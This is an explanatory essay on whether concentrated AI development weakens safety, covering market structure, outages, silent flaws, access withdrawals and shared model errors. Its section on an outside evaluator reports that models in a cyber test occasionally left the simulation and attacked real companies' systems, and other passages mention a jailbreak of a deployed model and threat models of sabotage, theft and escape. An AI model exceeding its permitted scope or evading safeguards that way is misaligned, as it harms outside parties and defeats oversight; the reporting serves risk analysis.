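# Does concentrated AI development make safety worse? Single points of failure and profit pressure

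## How concentrated is AI development, and what is the worry about safety?

Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies produce an industry's output or control its essential inputs. AI is concentrated in both ways. A handful of frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability, make the general-purpose models that other businesses build into search engines, hospital software, banking systems and programming tools. These developers depend on a small group of firms for chips and data centres.

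Critics argue that this concentration makes AI less safe for two reasons. Very many users rely on the same few suppliers, so one fault can do damage in many places at once, and companies that seek profit take risks that could harm other people. People often make these arguments together, but they are partly in tension, because dependence comes from having too few suppliers, whereas companies rush largely because they have rivals.

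### Who supplies what

A frontier model depends on a chain of suppliers. Specialised machines print the chips. Chip designers, above all Nvidia, sell the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, and cloud companies house those chips in data centres and rent them out. A developer trains the model, and outside evaluators test it for dangerous behaviour if they get access.

The best recent overview of these markets is *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its data on models run to April 2026, but its market shares for chips and cloud date from 2023. Goldstein and Salib (2026) name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI" as the companies at the very top in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*.

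| Layer | How few suppliers | Weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | One company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips | Several companies make the older kinds of machine |
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023 (OECD) | Three years old; leaves out AI chips that are not GPUs, such as Google's |
| Cloud | Three companies had 74% of the world market in 2023 (OECD) | Three years old; covers all cloud services, not only AI |
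| Frontier models | Three or four developers at the highest capability (Goldstein and Salib); eight that offer the best quality for some price (OECD) | Counts of companies, not shares of use |
| Outside evaluators | No good market-share figure | Access limits evaluators more than numbers do |

The last row needs explanation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, training now costs too much for independent scientists to repeat, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. This leaves evaluators dependent on what developers choose to show them.

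Counting each layer separately also makes the industry look more divided than it is. Google designs AI chips, runs a large cloud business and trains frontier models. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's chips are new competition for Nvidia, so a company that expands into another layer can add a supplier there. But rival developers may also rent from the same cloud and use the same chips, in which case a breakdown there would stop several of them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason.

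### Why entry is costly

A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. By comparison, answering one more question with the finished model costs very little.

If $F$ is the fixed cost of training, $c$ the cost of answering one query and $Q$ the number of queries, the total cost is

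$$C(Q) = F + cQ,$$

and the average cost per query is $F/Q + c$, which falls as $Q$ grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training costs $1 billion. A company that answers 100 billion queries has to recover one cent of training cost from each. A newcomer that spends as much on training and answers 1 billion queries has to recover a dollar from each.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two firms sharing it: $C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$. With the cost function above, supplying the market with two firms costs exactly $F$ more, because the second firm must also pay for training.

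Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied this reasoning to foundation models, the large models that developers and their customers adapt to many different uses. They concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, while models behind the frontier would face intense competition. Scale was the main reason for the tendency towards monopoly, but there were three others. One model can both plan holidays and check code, so a company with a single general model undercuts specialists. Experienced engineers are scarce, and most already work for the leading companies. Large technology companies also own data that nobody else can train on.

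Users' conversations with a chatbot can also become training data, which improves the model and brings in more users. Vipra and Korinek thought this loop fairly weak compared with the economies of scale, though the OECD still lists it among the risks to competition.

Outside funding does not easily reduce concentration. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that start-ups that grow with public or private funding become attractive targets for the dominant companies to buy. An attempt to create a rival can therefore end up enlarging an incumbent.

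### A lead that keeps changing

So much for the theory. What has happened since 2023 does not look much like a monopoly forming.

The OECD tracks the best model a customer can buy at each price, a set it calls the AI Economic Frontier. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from 2 to 8, and a place on it typically lasted only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 to 47, and the price of using a language model, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80%. However, a developer can reach this frontier with a cheap model of middling ability, so the rise to 8 does not mean that eight companies can build the most capable model in the world.

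Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a better measure for that question, a single capability score that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and between then and June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's news report on the count, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, took it as a sign that competition had become much fiercer.

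That is probably right, but the count exaggerates it. Epoch AI counts models rather than companies, so it records a change of leader even when a company's new model overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. OpenAI therefore led for 194 days in a row, well over half as long as GPT-4 did. Epoch AI also treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to distinguish from noise.

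Goldstein and Salib go further and deny that AI is a natural monopoly. Their main argument is that a company willing to be six months late can match the leader for a fraction of the price, which they call fast-following. Capability follows a power law in training compute, so each further gain takes a multiple of the computation that the last one took, and the final step to the frontier is by far the most expensive. Better algorithms also keep lowering the computation needed to reach any given level. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose v3 model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. The pattern has held since then. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in 2026.

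They also think user data matters less than it used to. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems in a virtual environment and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Engineers can build these environments without data from a billion users. They also argue that some market power is useful, since a company that expects to earn nothing from an invention has little reason to pay for it.

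The fast-following argument is good, but it covers only models. Goldstein and Salib deliberately set aside chips, cloud computing and companies that span several layers, where the OECD sees some of the most persistent concentration. Even a free model has to run on somebody's chips. Their claim that followers will probably keep up indefinitely is also a forecast, and Vipra and Korinek described one way it could be wrong. If models become able to improve themselves, a leader that invests heavily enough could turn a short lead into a lasting one.

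### Concentrated and competitive at once

An industry with very few companies can still be fiercely competitive. The number of companies depends mostly on the cost of entering the industry. How hard they compete depends on how similar their products are and how easily customers can switch.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone builds a second, the two owners undercut each other until the price covers only plastic and labour, and neither recovers the cost of the building. That prospect would ordinarily deter anyone from building the second factory, but in AI several companies have made the equivalent investment. Each can charge more than its running costs only while its model is better than the others, and at the frontier that lead has lately lasted only weeks. The fixed cost that keeps newcomers out therefore also gives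 the existing companies a strong reason to hurry.

Easy switching can both help and hurt safety. Customers who can move to another supplier are less exposed when their current one fails, but they can also leave because a rival released its model a month earlier, which can pressure suppliers to rush.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the critics' case runs roughly like this:

1. A small number of models, from a few developers, underlie applications in many sectors.
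2. When many applications depend on one model, a fault in that model can reach all of them at once.
3. A developer that delays a release to make it safer can lose customers to one that does not.
4. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who neither made it nor bought it, so the developer does not bear the full cost.
5. Because of 3 and 4, developers take more risk than is good for society as a whole.
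6. Therefore concentrated AI development makes AI less safe.

Steps 1 and 2 describe a single point of failure, a part whose failure stops or corrupts the whole system. They would hold even if no developer sought a profit. Step 4 describes an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than whoever causes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that makes fake intimate images, which harms the people shown in them without that harm being reflected in the product's price. Together with step 3, this may lead to a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety standards for fear of losing to the others.

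The argument is weakest at steps 3 to 5, which do not mention concentration. A lone developer could also ignore harm to outsiders, but it would have no competitors to fear, while each of a hundred developers would have many. To get from step 5 to step 6, a critic has to show that a few large rivals behave worse than one company would, or than many would, and economists' models of racing do not settle that in advance.

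The argument for more suppliers also has a gap. Adding suppliers reduces the danger in step 2 only if their models do not all have the same fault, and separately developed models may share more weaknesses than their different names suggest.

### Where the argument came from

The worry about dependence goes back at least to 2021, when Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" and warned of "homogenization", in which many applications built on the same model all inherit its defects. A related term, "algorithmic monoculture", means that many decision-makers use the same model, or models built from shared components.

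In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described three ways that relying on one foundation model could cause widespread harm. Errors or biases in the model could pass unnoticed into everything built on it. An attacker could tamper with the training data and corrupt every later version. The supplier could also cut off access, perhaps to businesses it had begun to compete with, and ruin companies that had no alternative.

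Their view of profit and competition was more mixed than that of many people who cite them. Intense competition could lead developers to skimp on safety research, and in that case they preferred a monopoly held by a responsible developer, because it would give society time to understand and regulate the technology. But a few rich companies could pay for faster progress towards dangerous capabilities, and would have more money to spend on influencing regulation in their favour. They recommended keeping the market open to new entrants while regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

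Bengio's group then covered the subject in its reviews for governments. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had a section on market concentration and single points of failure, and the full *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 kept it. The 2025 report lists finance, healthcare and cybersecurity as the most exposed sectors, and describes how a security flaw in one dominant model might expose banks and government agencies to attack at the same time. It also acknowledges that nobody has an established method for modelling how far such a failure would spread, which matters because the size of the danger is in dispute.

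The 2026 edition has no such section. It still covers the worry, but in two places. Single points of failure now appear under problems of institutional design, and the trade-off between speed and safety appears under market failures, where the text attributes it to competition rather than concentration. The split makes sense because steps 1 and 2 have little to do with steps 3 to 5, but it means that no single section connects the two halves of the argument.

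### Worse than what?

To say that concentration makes AI less safe is to compare it with something, and critics often leave the something out. There are four arrangements worth comparing:

- One developer. Everybody depends on it, and no competitor hurries it.
- A few rivals. Users have some alternatives, and each company can see the others gaining on it.
- Many rivals. Economists would call the move to this arrangement fragmentation, the division of an industry's development among more competing companies. Users depend less on any one of them, provided the models really differ, but more companies have to behave well.
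- Open release. Developers publish their models' weights, so users can run a model without its maker's permission or continued existence. So can people who mean harm, and the maker cannot call back the copies.

Open release can accompany any of the other three, since even a monopolist could publish its weights. The present industry is a mixture. A few rivals compete at the frontier, and many more developers are close behind, a good number of them with open-weight models. All of them rely on a chip market that came close to having one supplier in 2023.

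## How can one developer's failure become everyone's failure?

A widely used model can pass on at least five different kinds of "fault" to everything built on it. The developer's service can go down. Its model can get worse without anyone noticing. Somebody can steal or sabotage the model. The developer can withdraw access, or a government can force it to. The people who run the company can also make a bad decision, and everyone else has to bear the consequences.

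| Failure | What spreads | How fast | Would users notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Loss of service | Minutes to hours | Yes, at once |
| Silent change or flaw | Worse answers in every product that uses the model | As fast as the developer rolls out the change; the harm can build up for weeks | Often not, or only as scattered complaints |
| Theft or sabotage | Theft puts a copy outside the developer's control; sabotage puts a hidden fault in every customer's product | Theft can be over before anyone discovers it; sabotage spreads with the next update | Probably not |
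| Withdrawal of access | Loss of service | Within hours, or after a notice period | Yes |
| Bad decision by leaders | The effects of one choice, sometimes on people who are not customers | Days to years | Only if the decision is public or the harm is plain |

Outages and withdrawals get much of the attention because they are obvious, which also makes them easier to deal with. If a hospital's AI system stops reading scans, the staff know they have to read the scans themselves, but if it starts to overlook one tumour in fifty, they may go on trusting it.

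### A hundred hospitals

Suppose a hundred hospitals use AI to read scans, and each hospital's system has a 1% chance of failing in any given month. The hospitals could either each have their own supplier, with the suppliers failing independently, or all share one.

Either way, the expected number of failures is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ hospital a month, so anyone who cares only about the average should be indifferent.

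The timing of the failures is very different, though. With independent suppliers, at least one hospital has a failure in $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of months, but nearly always only a few do. The chance that all hundred fail in the same month is $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$, which is effectively zero. With a shared supplier, no hospital has a failure in 99 months out of 100, and all hundred fail in the remaining month.

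How much this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. When one hospital is in trouble, its neighbours can take the urgent cases. When all of them are in trouble, there are no neighbours to help. Suppose that harm grows with the square of $N$, the number of hospitals that fail in the same month. Expected harm is then

$$\text{shared: } 0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$$

$$\text{independent: } \mathrm{Var}(N) + (\mathrm{E}[N])^2 = 100 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 + 1^2 = 1.99$$

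The shared supplier does about 50 times as much harm, although the average number of failures is the same. It would have to be about 50 times as reliable to cancel out that difference. Its monthly chance of failure would have to fall from 1% to roughly 0.02%, or from one failure about every eight years to one about every 420 years.

The 50-fold penalty for sharing a supplier depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of failures. If harm were proportional to the number of failures, there would be no penalty. If it grew with the cube, the penalty would be about 2,000-fold. A big specialist supplier may also be more reliable than a small one, because it can afford engineers who watch the system day and night, but it would have to be 50 times more reliable to offset the penalty, which would be hard.

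### What a second supplier adds

The obvious remedy is a backup supplier. Suppose the hospitals add one, and each of the two suppliers is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01\%$ of the time, which is well below the hospitals' 0.02% limit.

Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's failures come from something the two have in common, perhaps a data centre that both rent. They are then down together

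$$0.1 \times 1\% + (0.9 \times 1\%)^2 \approx 0.11\%$$

of the time, about eleven times as often as independence would suggest. Common causes account for more than nine-tenths of that. A third supplier would hardly help, because whatever takes out the first two together would presumably take out the third as well. To get down to 0.02% with two suppliers, the hospitals would need no more than about one failure in a hundred to have a common cause.

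A backup is still worth having, since it cuts downtime by a factor of nine. But once the hospitals have two suppliers, they would do better to look for the part both suppliers share than to pay for a third. The shared part is hard to find, because customers of two AI services usually cannot see which data centres, chips and software each service uses.

The calculation also assumes that the backup can handle everybody at once. Suppose two suppliers each handle 50 units of work and have room for 60. If one goes down, all 100 units go to the other, which may then go down too. Two companies that share no parts can therefore fail together because they have the same customers.

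### Outages in 2025 and 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services broke down around the world. India Today NE's *Microsoft struggles to restore Outlook, teams and Copilot services after global outage* (2026) reports that complaints to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, spread to 74 countries and territories within about an hour. Downdetector counts complaints, so it is a better guide to how fast an outage spreads than to how many people it affects. Some services were down for nearly 18 hours, according to NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026).

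Microsoft traced the outage to a network upgrade that had introduced a fault, which surfaced only after a later change. The process that sets up secure connections became overwhelmed, and servers stopped handling requests. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) adds that restarted servers could fail again as soon as traffic returned. Microsoft therefore had to restore its services in stages. A backup AI supplier could have the same problem if a rival's customers all switched to it in the same hour.

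The outage often stopped Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, from loading or answering, and cut off its access to users' emails, calendars and files. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported faults in their Microsoft connectors, which let their models work with a customer's Microsoft documents and messages. A company that had chosen Claude over Copilot to be less dependent on Microsoft could still have found Claude unable to read its email. But there is no sign that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models themselves stopped working.

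*Microsoft discovers AI can't keep the email going* (Gongloff, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are Microsoft 365 customers, so the dependence is mutual. It also lists Japan, Australia and the Philippines among the countries whose governments could not access their email.

Other outages have hit AI services more directly. Geo News' *Microsoft Copilot hit by major global outage* (2025) reports that Copilot failed worldwide on 9 December 2025, both as a standalone service and inside Word, Excel and Teams. Microsoft had not given a cause at the time.

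*Life comes at you fast*, a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, mentions an Anthropic incident that lasted about an hour and a half. It left Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with "one nine" of availability (at least 90% but less than 99%) over the previous 60 days and two nines (at least 99%) over the previous 90. Claude Code had therefore been down for more than 14 hours in 60 days, but for no more than about 22 hours in 90, so the 1% in the hospital calculation is not a pessimistic figure for an AI service.

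### Flaws that users cannot see

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in detail how a fault spread largely unnoticed. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company divided traffic among servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

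Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made the system exclude the most likely next word.

Users had been complaining since early August, but the complaints looked routine, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. The last part of the routing fix went out on 18 September, more than six weeks after the error began. The company's own tests had missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

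The routing error's effect on customers depended on where they bought the model. At its peak, it misrouted 16% of requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon's cloud, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A single developer can therefore give its customers some of the benefit of independent suppliers by running its model on separate systems. But the separate systems also made the problem harder to diagnose, because the bugs caused different symptoms in different places and the complaints did not point to any one cause.

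Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes between 4 March and 16 April 2026, the last of which the company undid on 20 April:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make answers faster. This was deliberate, and a notice in the product explained it. The company reversed it on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff".
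- A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. It got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test.
- An instruction to keep answers short made the model worse at programming. It had passed weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Businesses that connected their own software directly to Anthropic's models escaped all three.

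Both accounts come from the company itself, and other developers may have had similar problems without publishing anything so thorough. Both concern the quality of answers and code, and neither reports that a model became dangerous. But a flaw in a model's safeguards could spread the same way. It would probably be harder to spot, because people complain about bad code, but someone who asks for help with a crime and gets it has no reason to complain.

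A large supplier does have one advantage here. A single hospital that sees a few odd results cannot tell whether they come from a flaw or bad luck, but the supplier could if it collected the results from all hundred hospitals and someone checked them.

### Losing access

A government order caused the most abrupt withdrawal of access in these two years. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an export-control directive on 12 June 2026, soon after the model's launch. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models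 off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

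The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to actively look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Officials may also have feared that a group with links to China would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos 5, the more powerful cybersecurity model underneath Fable 5, but the only sources for this are anonymous.

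Whether the suspension made anybody safer depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. The effect on customers is clearer. They lost access the same evening to Anthropic's newest model, which the company says was available to hundreds of millions of people, but they could still use its older models.

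Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently stop every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. If that is right, two American suppliers are less independent than they look. A hospital in Portugal that uses one as a backup for the other could lose both because of a single US government decision.

Commercial withdrawals have so far been milder. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which also owns the rival developer xAI, had just bought Cursor, a popular programming tool. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to Musk's admission in court that xAI had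 used OpenAI's output to train its models, a practice called distillation.

Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of the tool's user traffic. He had reason to make the loss sound small, but users could still reach those models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic also promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. The disruption was minor because Cursor had eleven weeks' notice and several other suppliers.

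There had been two earlier cases. AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts that in June 2025 Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for benchmarking before a major launch. In all three disputes, the customer was a rival of its supplier or looked likely to join one. Vipra and Korinek described this danger in 2023. It grows as developers start competing with the companies they supply.

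### One contractor, four developers

Few outside evaluators can do the most demanding tests of new models. Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 35 employees, is one of them, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays reporting by CNBC. In 2026, mistakes in one of Irregular's tests led to incidents with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

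The test simulated an attack on a fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the engineers had unknowingly given the company a name that matched a real website, and that the test environment had internet access that Irregular had not intended. In fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, usually after hundreds of steps, a model went outside the simulation and attacked real systems. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of its own case, which is much the same.

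The public took a while to find out that these cases belonged together. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, OpenAI and Meta followed in early August, and Google's confirmation came only on 18 September. When Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked in August whether other clients had the same problem, Irregular declined to answer. (The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a different event.)

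Irregular argues that the cases are not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. He is right that there was more than one incident, since Google's model alone broke into three companies' systems. But the shared cause is what matters for concentration, because having four competing developers instead of one gave no protection against this common-cause failure. The harm was also an externality, because it fell on organisations outside the test.

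Constantin thinks the affair is about managing suppliers rather than what models can do. That is mostly fair, but the models also had something in common. Irregular says that most frontier models could easily exploit the website, and models from several developers did attack it. Researchers have directly measured whether models from different companies generally make the same mistakes.

A less noticeable error in a shared test could do more damage. If a test failed to detect a dangerous ability, every developer that relied on it might release a model with that ability, and there would be no break-in to prompt an investigation. Having more evaluators would help with this, but having more developers would not. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they are still working with Irregular.

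### When any one developer can do the damage

In the hospital example, extra suppliers help as long as they do not share a hidden weakness, but for some other harms, extra developers make things worse.

Suppose that each developer has a 2% chance, over some period, of causing a catastrophe that hits everyone, including people who have never used its products. If $n$ developers carry that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

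$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

If each developer independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 2% with one developer, 5.9% with three and 18.3% with ten. Ten developers would each have to cut their own risk to about 0.2% to keep the combined risk at 2%.

Shared weaknesses make it more likely that all the hospitals fail together, but they have the opposite effect on risk when a single developer's failure is enough for a catastrophe. They make failures bunch together, so the chance of at least one is lower than 18.3%. If the ten developers always failed together or not at all, it would be 2% again. That is little comfort, because whatever would cause a catastrophe at one developer would cause one at all of them.

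The 2% is illustrative, and the formula holds it fixed as $n$ changes. That is a big assumption, because competition might raise or lower each developer's risk.

Outages, withdrawals of access and most silent flaws fit the hospital example because they mainly hurt people who depend on the supplier. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that escapes its developer's control, fits the second calculation. It can harm people who aren't customers of any developer, and other developers' good behaviour does nothing to protect them.

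Theft fits the second calculation too. A thief who wants a powerful model needs only one developer with weak security. The stolen copy can run on the thief's own machines without the original safeguards, while the original goes on working and its users notice nothing. (Distillation is different, because it uses a model's answers to train another model and leaves the original's weights where they are.)

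Concentration has mixed effects on the risk from sabotage. Someone who plants a hidden fault in a dominant model affects nearly everybody. With ten smaller models, each successful attempt affects fewer people, but the saboteur has ten companies to try.

Bad decisions by a developer's leaders can harm only its own users or everyone. Anthropic's choice to reduce Claude Code's reasoning was a small decision that affected only the product's users. A decision to release a dangerous model despite warnings could affect everyone. A developer may have separate teams for testing, security and monitoring, but all three answer to the same few leaders, who can weaken them all at once.

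Such decisions are hard to identify from outside, even afterwards. Gongloff asks whether Microsoft's heavy staff cuts in 2026 made the November outage worse, but concedes it is impossible to say.

So the number of developers that would best limit outages may make catastrophes more likely. The two dangers may come from different models, though, which makes the conflict less severe. A hospital can probably read scans well with a model some way behind the frontier, so there could be many suppliers of such models and still very few companies at the frontier. But other developers catch up. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds, an ability that only three companies have in January may be available to anyone by the summer.

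### How far would a failure spread?

Finance is a good place to look for data because its regulators worry about many banks failing for the same reason. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, survey those firms about their use of AI and the outside companies that supply it. These surveys can show how many firms name the same supplier, but they provide much less information about what would happen if that supplier failed. A bank that uses a model to summarise meetings counts as a customer, as does one that uses the same model to block fraudulent payments. A bank may also unknowingly depend on a model built into software it bought from another company.

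An editorial in the Financial Express after the Microsoft outage argues that a backup of a company's data is not much use if its employees cannot log in. It says regulators should make sure that banks, hospitals and public services have working alternatives to their dominant technology suppliers, without breaking up successful platforms.

The *International AI Safety Report* conceded that nobody has an established method for predicting how far a failure would spread. The hospital calculations take the share of common-cause failures as given, but a real forecast would have to estimate that share. It would also require information about which products use which models, how quickly customers could switch and how much spare capacity the other suppliers had. Much of that information is private, and some is unknown to anyone. For example, Microsoft's fault went unnoticed until a later change to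 the network exposed it, and Irregular's initial check of the fictional company's name missed the real website.

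## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

A hospital that adds a second AI supplier hopes the second model will catch what the first one misses. But if both models overlook the same tumours, the hospital is still in an algorithmic monoculture. The share of failures with a common cause, which was an assumed figure in the hospital calculation, will then be high.

Researchers have compared the mistakes of hundreds of models and found that models from different companies share far more mistakes than they would by chance. Switching to another company's model removes only part of the overlap. It is less clear how much of the remaining overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

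### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than the humans. They proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people if both used human evaluators.

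A small example with invented numbers shows why. There are three candidates, two good and one weak. Two human evaluators rank them independently, and each ranks the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The algorithm ranks the weak candidate first only 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%, so it is less likely to make the worst mistake. Nobody prefers one good candidate over the other.

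If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on a single list. One of them therefore gets the weak candidate whenever that person is first or second, which is 50% of the time. If both use humans, the first firm hires the weak candidate 20% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm does so if its own evaluator ranked that person first (20%), or second behind the candidate who has just gone (half of 30%). The chance that somebody hires the weak candidate is then

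$$0.20 + 0.80 \times (0.20 + 0.15) = 0.48$$

The same reasoning gives one firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate in each case:

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 24% | 25.75% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 17% | 25% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up at 25% instead of 24%. With separate evaluators, the second firm to hire gets a fresh opinion, but with a shared list it has to take the next name.

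One percentage point is not much, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are often small too. In one, the firms' combined result is about 4% worse. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They could construct cases with far bigger losses. But under one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another it can help. If the algorithm is much better than the humans, its accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

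Later work gives less cause for concern about this kind of harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on losses in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Raghavan himself now thinks critics have overstated the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden conclude that some objections to monoculture have force but that none is decisive against it in general.

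### Counting shared failures

An average can look fine while the same few people lose out every time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this outcome homogenization, and proposed measuring it by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

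If two systems each fail 10% of people independently, we would expect both to fail the same person 1% of the time. If this actually happens 4% of the time, $H = 4$. A value of 1 means joint failures are no more common than we would expect if the systems failed independently.

They used this measure to test whether systems that share components fail the same people. In one test, they trained separate models on US census records to predict whether somebody had a job, a low income or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each model learned from different people in the same survey. Sharing the records generally raised $H$, though not in every run. The models' error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, so a customer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the difference in $H$.

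The results for shared foundation models were mixed. For images, the researchers built some classifiers of celebrity photographs on top of CLIP, a foundation model for pictures, and trained others from scratch. The classifiers trained from scratch failed together more often than those that shared CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They guessed that CLIP's much larger training set had kept the classifiers built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs.

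The text results were closer to what the researchers expected. Classifiers that left the foundation model unchanged had the most joint failures. But a method that left 99.92% of the model's parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as one that adjusted all of them. A shared foundation model therefore doesn't guarantee shared failures, and counting shared parameters is a poor way to predict them.

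These were small laboratory models. Many of the same researchers then studied products that companies were selling. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used three years of results from systems that recognised spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. For each task, it compared three competing systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM.

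On one set of spoken digits, Microsoft's system got 22% of recordings wrong, IBM's 26% and Google's 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on $0.217 \times 0.259 \times 0.472 \approx 2.7\%$ of recordings. The actual rate was 12.9%, so $H$, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected one, is nearly 5. Joint failures were more common than expected on all 11 datasets.

Competition between the companies did little to fix these shared mistakes. On average, only 10% of a system's improvement was on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those where it could have improved. On one dataset, Amazon's system corrected 78 cases in one year that all three systems had been getting wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong.

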